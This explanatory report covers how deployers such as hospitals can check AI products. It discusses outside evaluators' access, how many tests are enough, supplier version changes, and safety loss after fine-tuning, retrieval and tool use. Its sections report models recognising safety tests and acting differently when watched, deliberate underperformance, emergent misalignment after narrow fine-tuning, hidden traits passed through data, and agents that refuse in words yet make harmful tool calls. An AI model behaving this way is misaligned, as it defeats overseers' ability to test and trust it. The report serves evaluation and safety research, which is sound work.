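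No regulator clears AI models in this way. China comes closest because it requires companies to file a security assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the public, but the assessment mostly covers forbidden content and produces no performance claim for a deployer to verify. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission about models with systemic risk, but not to get its approval.

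The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed a system much closer to the FDA's in *Safe before sale* (2023). Developers of the most advanced models would have had to prove to a regulator that a model was safe enough before selling it. The regulator would have had direct access to the evidence and the model, industry fees would have funded the work, and checks would have continued after release. Governments have not adopted the plan, and the leading developers have instead begun to invite outside evaluators on agreed terms.

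In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR "employee-like access", and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, so they cannot hold shares in the company. METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in public, when its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research.

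Readers still cannot see much of the evidence that persuades evaluators. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them rested on the missing material. A reader therefore has to trust METR's judgement, much as a laboratory trusts the FDA's, although METR cannot stop a release.

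In November 2026, OpenAI announced four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Like the FDA, it will examine the quality of the developer's evidence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings.

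According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work.

Critics told NPR that the arrangement falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that the evaluators could not read internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

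Even with generous access, these evaluators would leave most of a deployer's questions unanswered, because they study deception, loss of control and the automation of AI research. None of them is responsible for confirming, for example, how often a model omits a diagnosis from a summary.

In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after deployment. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps, including a lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and gaps in independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and power to stop dangerous activity. The committee believes the most capable models are "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks".

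One argument against requiring approval before release is that the FDA's method is hard to apply to general-purpose models. The FDA judges a test for a stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose. The agency can also compare a new TSH test with an established method, whereas experts have not agreed how to measure a model's safety or what score should count as a pass. An official approval based on weak tests could give deployers false confidence. Approval would also take time, which would delay safer replacements along with riskier models, and large developers could bear the cost more easily than small ones. Approval might also come too late, because developers use new models internally before they release them, a problem that the Commons committee lists separately.

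These objections are strong arguments against certifying a model as safe for every use, but weaker ones against requiring an independent reviewer to examine the developer's evidence before release and publish an opinion. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that AI developers, like the laboratories whose applications New York turned down, could benefit from independent review.

### Models that recognise a test

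An assay can't distinguish a patient's specimen from an inspector's, even if the laboratory's staff can, but an AI model can respond to signs that a situation is artificial. Testers often notice this because the model mentions those signs in its written reasoning. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports, for example, that DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted that a scenario was probably fictional.

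OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, found the same tendency in several Chinese models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them, Kimi K2.6, scored 60% on the lab's measure of test recognition. Chow writes that the Chinese models had risen from near zero to almost the level of American ones within a few months.

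A test result can still be right when the model recognises the test, since the model may remark on the artificial setting and then act as it would have anyway. But Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Tests of a model's tendencies are the most vulnerable, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being observed would pass them. Capability tests can also give wrong results if a model does worse on purpose. Ordinary application tests are probably safer, because a model has little reason to read a cardiology note differently when someone is checking.

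Repeating the developer's test would not solve the problem. If a hospital ran the same scenarios and got the same reassuring score, the model might have recognised them as a test both times. As with the biotin errors, the results could agree and still be wrong. The AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, testers will lose their main way of knowing that a model has recognised a test.

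More realistic tests should be harder for a model to recognize as tests. AIAIAI.FYI points out that inconsistent data or implausible responses from a simulated tool can give a test away. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, where they are doing real work. Deployers can test with material that a developer would struggle to imitate. A hospital, for example, can try a tool on last week's charts through its own records system.

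## What a deployer of an unmodified model can check

A hospital that uses a note-summarising tool exactly as supplied is in much the same position as a laboratory that runs a cleared TSH test by the manufacturer's instructions. The best-documented reason for testing a tool the hospital hasn't changed comes from an older kind of medical software.

### A sepsis model that did worse on site

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic, the supplier of the San Diego summariser, also sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

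Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's past scores with the outcomes of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The main measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. It ranges from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect model. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. According to Hospital Pharmacy Europe, they estimated that doctors who followed the alerts would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case of sepsis.

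Epic had not miscalculated its figure, but one of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to hospitals or patients. A hospital that copied Epic's method might have confirmed the figure and still have bought a tool that predicted sepsis poorly. A deployer therefore has to check both that the supplier measured the right thing and that its figure holds up locally.

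Results also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had switched to it. The new version beat the old one at every site, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. That range fell to between 0.72 and 0.83 when the researchers judged every 15-minute score separately over a whole stay. The score at which the model caught 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare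 in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's alert level, it would have missed more cases than it expected.

They recommended that every hospital validate the model locally. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using its second version, and more than 100 organisations were still running the first.

All four health systems retrained the second version before using it, which made them modifiers, so the newer study doesn't measure how well that version works as supplied. The 2021 result is better evidence of that. A hospital also eventually learns which patients had sepsis, whereas no later event reveals that a language model's summary left out a transplant work-up. The same kind of check is therefore harder for a summariser, and probably at least as necessary.

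### Four checks for an AI product

The four properties that a laboratory verifies each suggest a check that a hospital could make with ordinary access to the product.

To check accuracy, the hospital can rerun some of the developer's or supplier's published tests on the version and settings it will use. It should choose results relevant to the job, such as the rate of invented facts in summaries. Often nobody will have published a relevant figure. In that case, the hospital can adapt the laboratory's split-specimen method by having the tool and a physician summarize the same chart, then asking a second physician to grade both summaries without knowing which is which. This also shows how often physicians leave things out.

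The equivalent of precision is consistency over repeated runs. A language model normally chooses its words partly by chance, so the same chart can produce different summaries. Customers could once reduce this variation by lowering the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. Anthropic removed it from the newest version of its programming interface in October, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Deployers of these models therefore have more reason to measure the variation.

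In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show how much a single run can miss. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and asked 18 models each question six times. They then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

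OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and met the stricter standard for 92.4% of groups. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2% of single tries but met the stricter standard for only 63.0% of groups. The gap between the two models was therefore 6.6 percentage points on single tries and 29.4 on the stricter standard. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half came from questions that it sometimes got right. A deployer who asks each question only once can easily miss the second kind.

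These figures probably overstate the problem for a notes tool, because the test included only questions that at least one recent model had answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text alone, the nine best models still met the stricter standard for only 83% to 97% of groups. Failing one question also only weakly predicted failing its near-copies, so a hospital that tries one phrasing or one chart learns less than it might expect about similar ones.

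The hospital could run 20 charts through its tool five times each and count how often all five summaries list the same diagnoses and medicines. If a diagnosis appears in only three of the five summaries, whether the doctor sees it depends on chance.

The equivalent of the reportable range is the range of input that the tool can handle. Testers could quickly find the San Diego tool's limit of 8,192 tokens by feeding it longer and longer charts. They could also try scanned pages, contradictory notes, and notes copied forward for years. When a chart exceeds the limit, the summariser could warn the doctor that the summary covers only the two latest notes, much as a laboratory flags a result beyond its reportable range.

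The last check, like the reference interval, concerns the local population. A children's hospital should test the model on children's charts, and a hospital whose staff write in two languages should test it in both. Each hospital should also include its own abbreviations and templates in the test, since the supplier may never have seen them.

### Testing a whole application for safety

These checks mostly concern ordinary use. A deployer also needs to know how the product responds when someone provokes it, and whether it says things that would be harmless elsewhere but are unacceptable in its setting. *Measuring What Matters*, by staff of Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, describes a method for testing both.

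1. The organisation lists the risks that matter in its own setting, starting from existing catalogues and the law, and consults its legal, product, technical and compliance staff. A maker of aircraft parts may care little about hateful content and a great deal about invented technical details. For a companion chatbot the priorities are roughly reversed.

2. It writes test prompts that resemble what its users would type. Each should target one risk, and they should range from blunt requests to known tricks for defeating safeguards. GovTech included Singlish, the local form of English, because developers train models mainly on Western material.

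3. It sends the prompts through a single connection to the whole application and looks only at what comes back. Testers need no view of the model, instructions or filters inside.

4. It grades the responses. Ready-made classifiers can spot openly harmful text but not a breach of local rules. A shop might want its refund chatbot to decline any conversation about self-harm, for example, and a classifier would pass a kind and sensible reply. GovTech therefore suggests treating refusal as a rough sign of safety in such cases, and checking the grader itself against human judgements.

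5. It calculates the share of safe responses and decides whether that is good enough. GovTech offers no general pass mark. It advises organisations to treat the first result as a baseline, read the failures by hand and test again periodically after release.

GovTech tried this on two public-facing chatbots. Its own list covered undesirable content, specialised advice (legal, financial and medical) and political content, which could make a government service look partisan. The team wrote 1,600 basic prompts and combined them with attack templates to make 33,600 harder ones. The two chatbots responded quite differently because their settings and contexts differed. A language model was the most effective tool for recognising refusals. The tests revealed risks early enough for the teams to deal with them before release.

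GovTech published no safety scores, so outsiders cannot tell how many faults the tests found or how much the fixes helped. The pilot also left out multi-turn conversations, although a determined attacker or a patient may keep trying after a first refusal. Refusal is a poor sign of safety for a summariser, because a doctor who gets no summary of an urgent case may lose time. GovTech makes the related point that its scores do not measure usefulness.

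The method estimates how well an application withstands simple or common attacks by an average or reasonably knowledgeable user, and it concentrates on present-day harms. A good score therefore gives no evidence about whether the underlying model could help someone design a weapon. This is one reason to take seriously GovTech's warning that application testing could shift the burden away from the developers of leading models. Another is cost, because if 500 hospitals each have to find the same flaw in the same model, together they will spend far more than the developer would have spent finding it once.

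### How many tests are enough

Suppose the hospital tests its summariser on 20 charts and finds no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n. If the true rate were above this bound, the tests would have found at least one serious error more than 95% of the time.

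| Charts tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses | Doctors' time at 10 minutes a chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 98% | about 3 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% | about 17 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 500 hours |

If a hospital checks the summaries of 20 charts and finds no serious errors, the model could still be making a serious error in one summary out of eight. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 summaries would appear about every other day at a hospital that produces 500 a day, but a check of 20 would almost certainly miss it.

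Finding one error in 300 charts raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The San Diego physicians reported false information 5 times across 147 summaries. If each report concerned a different summary, the rate was 3.4%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 8%.

Reviewers also miss things, especially omissions. If they notice only half of the serious ones, 300 clean charts support a bound of about 2%. The tests also have to be independent. Running one chart 300 times shows how consistent the model is but little about how it handles other patients. GovTech's 33,600 harder prompts came from 1,600 originals, so they provide less information than 33,600 independent prompts would.

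Laboratories can use small samples because most of the properties they verify are quantities. Each measurement shows the size of the error, and 20 repeats will typically estimate the spread of a TSH method to within about a sixth. TSH measurements also tend to change smoothly with concentration, so good results at low, middle and high levels are evidence about the levels in between. By contrast, a model's summary that passes gives little sign of how close it came to failing, and the model may do differently on the next chart. Small samples can easily miss rare failures in assays too, as the biotin errors showed.

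The calculation hardly applies to failures that somebody provokes. It assumes that future inputs will resemble the ones tested, but an attacker picks the input. A trick that turns up by chance once in a billion requests will work every time for a person who knows it. More random tests would not help much, so the deployer needs skilled people to search for such tricks. Most of these people work for developers or specialist testing groups.

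Hospitals can find ordinary faults more efficiently than by random sampling if they know which inputs tend to cause them. Suppose a fault affects one summary in 1,000 overall, but one in 10 among the longest charts. Testing 20 of the longest charts would have an 88% chance of exposing it. Searching for input limits is therefore valuable, and suppliers have a reason to tell deployers which conditions cause faults.

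Hospitals could also pool their results. Epic gave its summariser the same instructions at every site, so if 150 hospitals each checked 20 different charts, they would have 3,000 tests of one product. They would have to agree on what counts as an error, and a combined error rate could hide different results at a hospital with unusual patients. Pooling still seems the most practical way for hospitals to study faults that occur once in 1,000 charts, unless the supplier does the large study.

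### When the supplier changes the product

All of these results describe the version the hospital tested. Laboratories keep running controls after they verify a test, and an AI product needs something similar because its supplier can change it remotely. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives two hypothetical cases.

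In the first example, a retailer buys a tool that screens job applications. The vendor later replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer one, and the tool's predictive accuracy changes significantly. The retailer changed nothing, but its earlier check covered a version of the tool it no longer uses.

The second case involves four systems from different vendors in one hospital. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C watches patients afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds. A's vendor then recalibrates A on newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a plan the vendor declared in advance, so by itself it probably counts as routine under the EU's AI Act.

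B and C, however, were built around the old scores. If the update moves some patients from high to low risk, C will require clearer signs of deterioration before it alerts a nurse. An improvement in A may therefore make C perform worse, even though nobody has changed C. A's vendor may not know that the other systems exist, so the hospital is the natural party to test the whole chain after a change to any part, though it may not have the staff to do so.

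Something close to the first case happened with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released for general use on August 13, 2026. On October 8, Google began sending every request for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The first entry about the change in Google's public log is dated the same day, although customers may have heard by other means. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their study because Google was already sending its requests to a successor.

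Newer models are usually better on average, but upgrading can still make a particular customer's product worse. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on Kelly and colleagues' stricter standard, compared with 83.4% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. At low effort, which is cheaper and faster, the newer model scored about 73% and the older one about 81%. The margins of error are several points wide, so the size of this reversal is uncertain. But a company that used low effort to save money could have upgraded because of the high-effort score and ended up with a less reliable product.

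A hospital can prepare for a new version by keeping a fixed set of test charts and storing the current version's summaries of them, since it can no longer run the old version after an automatic switch. When the new version arrives, the hospital runs it on the same charts and has doctors concentrate on the differences. Suppose that on 12 of 300 charts exactly one version made a serious error, and that in 10 of those 12 it was the new version. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

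Participants in a 2024 workshop described in Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* recommended that companies that build models into products re-test continuously. They also advised evaluators to keep some test material private so that developers cannot train on it.

### Notice, fixed versions and news of faults

Suppliers differ in how much warning they give and in what they promise to hold constant. The details for Google in the table come from the company's 2026 changelog. DigitalOcean, also in the table, is a cloud company that hosts other developers' models.

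| Supplier | What a customer can hold fixed | Notice before retirement | How customers hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated versions of many models | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews; less if safety requires it | Email to customers using the model, and a public list |
| Anthropic | The model behind each full model name | At least 60 days | Email to customers of its own service, and a public list |
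| Google | Named versions, until Google redirects them; names ending in "latest" move to newer models | From same-day redirection of Gemini 3.7 Flash to over 3 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash | Public log |
| DigitalOcean | Recent stable versions | 14 days | Email and a notice on its website |

A model's behaviour can change slightly even when its version is fixed. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model name will stay the same, but the software around the model can change, including the safety classifiers and the code that selects each word. Anthropic says that updates to this software occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. No new version is announced when this happens, so a hospital would need to run a few control charts regularly to notice.

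The promised periods also have exceptions. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. Golchini and colleagues used that model for their emergency department summariser. OpenAI recommends replacing it with GPT-6 Luna, which was right on 74.8% of single tries in Kelly and colleagues' study but met the stricter standard for only 25.6% of groups. Those scores don't show that it would summarise notes worse than GPT-4o, but a hospital should compare the two on its own charts before it switches. OpenAI gives customers much the same advice.

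Three months is enough time to check 300 charts, but probably too little for 3,000. Sixty days is tight for a hospital that needs a committee's approval, and 14 days would barely be enough to check 20 charts.

Customers who buy through an intermediary may get less warning before a model is retired. Anthropic tells users of cloud platforms to look up retirement dates instead of waiting for an email, and Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they operate. In a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer pointed out that one Google page gave no shutdown date for that model while another gave October 20, 2026. If a hospital buys a finished tool that uses an OpenAI model, OpenAI's email would go to the software company or its cloud provider, and the hospital would depend on them to pass it on.

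These notices cover planned changes, while faults are reported separately. If a summariser counts as high-risk under the AI Act, then once those rules apply, in late 2027 or 2028, a hospital that identifies a serious incident will have to tell the supplier and the authorities. The supplier will have to monitor the product after sale, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant, and inform deployers, where applicable, if it concludes that the product breaks the rules. Only one hospital and its supplier might know about a lesser fault, even when hundreds of other hospitals run the same version. A purchase contract can cover some of these faults by requiring the supplier to warn the hospital before it changes the model and to report serious errors that other customers have found.

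## How far safety results survive adaptation

Most companies that build on a general-purpose model change it in some way, so the developer's safety results describe a slightly different product from the one people use. Researchers measure how much this matters by running the same test before and after a change. Usually they make harmful requests and count how often the model refuses, which shows how well the developer's built-in protections still work.

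### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The concern that adaptation could weaken a model's safety training dates from 2023, when Meta released its Llama weights and OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets could have this effect even when nobody intended it, though harmful data did more damage.

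Later work has shown how much the loss varies. *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned four open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on up to five kinds of harmless data. Each run made one pass through a dataset using LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on to the weights. The paper then averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the change in this average in percentage points.

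| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than before. Training on maths had little effect on any of them, but training on code lowered refusals by 64.5 points in one model and by only 0.3 in another. A modifier therefore could not have predicted the drop from the type of data alone.

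The same team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, which is close to what a software company might do for a hospital. The model's score on medical exam questions hardly changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%. But its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and the model began to answer questions about making illegal substances. A company that tested only medical accuracy would have missed this change.

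Standard safety tests can also miss problems. The researchers also fine-tuned a lending assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its general refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts that tried to draw it into unfair lending, the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The fine-tuned model refused none of those prompts, and the original model had refused only 8.3%, so the original was already a bad choice for this job.

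Companies also download models that others have fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited publicly released fine-tuned versions of two small models on 15 sets of test questions. Three other models graded the answers by majority vote. Eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B averaged 50.9 out of 100 for safety, 4.9 points below Meta's own instruction-trained version. Four versions of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss in safety (64.7 against 64.0), but their score for accepting harmless requests fell by 20.1 points.

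These averages are less reliable than they look. One of the eight Llama entries is the raw model from before Meta's instruction training, which isn't a fine-tune in the usual sense and had the largest gap. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points, and individual results range from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. Among the Qwen versions, a coding model's safety score fell by 13.5 points, while the score of a model trained to call software functions rose by 18.5. The second model also refused far more harmless requests, so it had probably become more reluctant in general.

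Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models rather than a random sample, and deliberately included some whose makers had tried to make them less safe. One model whose maker had tried to remove its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the original, which suggests that the measure is rough. All three graders agreed on 22.4% of the items they judged.

### Harmless fine-tuning that left safety intact

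In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council object that researchers have often picked training settings arbitrarily, whereas a company would pick the settings that make the model best at its job. They trained four open models on five harmless datasets, with five passes through the data, and asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions.

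Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the training data, then declined. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, Qwen-4B was safer, and Llama-1B was worse on average. After training on school maths, for example, the most accurate version of Qwen-4B gave harmful answers to 8.5% of the questions, down from 27.0%, while the figure for Llama-1B rose from 9.4% to 11.2%.

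*SafeTune* stopped after one pass, which may explain part of its disagreement with Vishnubhotla and colleagues. The two teams also measured different things. If a model answers a dangerous question with harmless general advice, Vishnubhotla's team would count the response as safe, but a refusal test would count it as a failure.

Their results also show that safety tests can easily mislead. When they trained Qwen-4B to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, it often answered the safety questions with a single letter too, and the grading model marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. After training on maths, Llama-8B looked safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, adds that scores vary, often substantially, with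 the training random seed and the temperature setting. For a modifier who runs one test once, a difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence that the model's safety has changed.

Medical models have mixed results as well. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares several with the general models they are based on. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. So medical fine-tuning can preserve safety, but a hospital can't assume that it has.

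### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves when nobody asks it for anything harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions it did this 20% of the time, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. The team first described the effect in February 2025 and called it "emergent misalignment".

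The effect did not appear when models were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a security lesson. The researchers infer that the model picks up on the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content. The affected models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a modifier who measured only refusals would probably have missed the problem.

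The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the test. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when a question resembled the training data, for instance by asking for an answer formatted as code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes other recent work in which the rate shifted substantially when different graders scored the same answers, and the usual test did not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

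Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences for the models to complete. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Only two of the open models showed it in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67.

That threshold seems to be specific to insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Betley and colleagues cite similar results from training on bad medical advice and from models with as few as half a billion weights. These cases are more worrying for deployers, because a business is more likely to have an archive of poor advice than thousands of deliberately insecure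 programs. However, most of the training data in this research was at least partly artificial. In one study that used real human mistakes, the misaligned answers were often incoherent, which would make them easier to notice.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every five steps and looked for the last one without a significant sign of misalignment. In five of the seven affected training runs, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o, but training it at a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues, studying a 32-billion-parameter model, had concluded that early stopping was unlikely to work because misalignment and skill at the task did not develop separately enough.

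The teams used different models and tests, so both may be right about their own cases. But Schreiber and Goldstein also found that under hostile prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, which suggests that the milder test missed something.

The cause is still unsettled. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If that holds up, part of the weakness is already in the model the developer supplies, and the developer might be able to look for it there.

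Carefully inspecting the training data may not rule the problem out. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers, then removed any with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. This supports Chae and colleagues' request that developers disclose which other models produced their training data.

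### Retrieved documents

Adding documents can make a model's answers less safe, even though its weights stay the same and a hospital might expect trusted documents to make the answers safer. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested this kind of adaptation, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), by putting 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first alone and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A separate model judged whether each answer was unsafe. Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

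The table splits the results by whether the paragraphs themselves contained a harmful answer to the question, which happened in only 5.3% of cases.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
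| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Because unsafe paragraphs were rare, most unsafe answers came from safe paragraphs. Models sometimes put a harmless fact to a harmful use, as when one turned a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Models also added their own knowledge even though the researchers had told them to use only the documents. Even one paragraph could change a model's behaviour significantly, and longer contexts made unsafe answers more likely.

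The researchers suspect that safety training rarely includes requests to summarise sources, so a model treats these as a different kind of task. A notes tool only summarises sources. Its users are mostly doctors with no reason to ask harmful questions, but a patient-facing product built the same way would be more exposed.

Adding documents doesn't always make a model less safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety barely changed with safe documents, and hostile prompts that worked against a model on its own tended to fail once the software added documents. Gemma-7B became slightly safer, but this is less reassuring because it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions in a separate test of how well it could use documents.

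### Tools and agent software

An agent can refuse in words and carry out the action anyway. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested seven open models on harmful requests with an optional tool. When a model made a harmful tool call, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, reports that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its safety with tools. In some cases the gap reached 66% of the requests the model had refused in chat.

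The average effect can be much smaller. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. In the main experiments, access to tools raised the share of harmful requests that models failed to refuse by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with increases for every model on every set of questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, but its rate still rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

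A model's behaviour may change even if it doesn't use a tool. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) links the loss of safety to the tool descriptions that agent software puts in the prompt. With these descriptions in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B behaved much less safely, and its internal signals separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly.

Fine-tuning for agent work can add to the loss of safety. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that models trained to carry out agent tasks became more likely to execute harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. A modifier who fine-tunes a model and connects it to tools therefore can't rely on a refusal rate that the developer measured in chat.

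### Methods that limit or repair the loss

Hahm and colleagues reduced the problem by automatically inserting a short piece of text at the start of each agent response. The text steered the agent towards refusing harmful requests, and the agent's performance on ordinary tasks held up.

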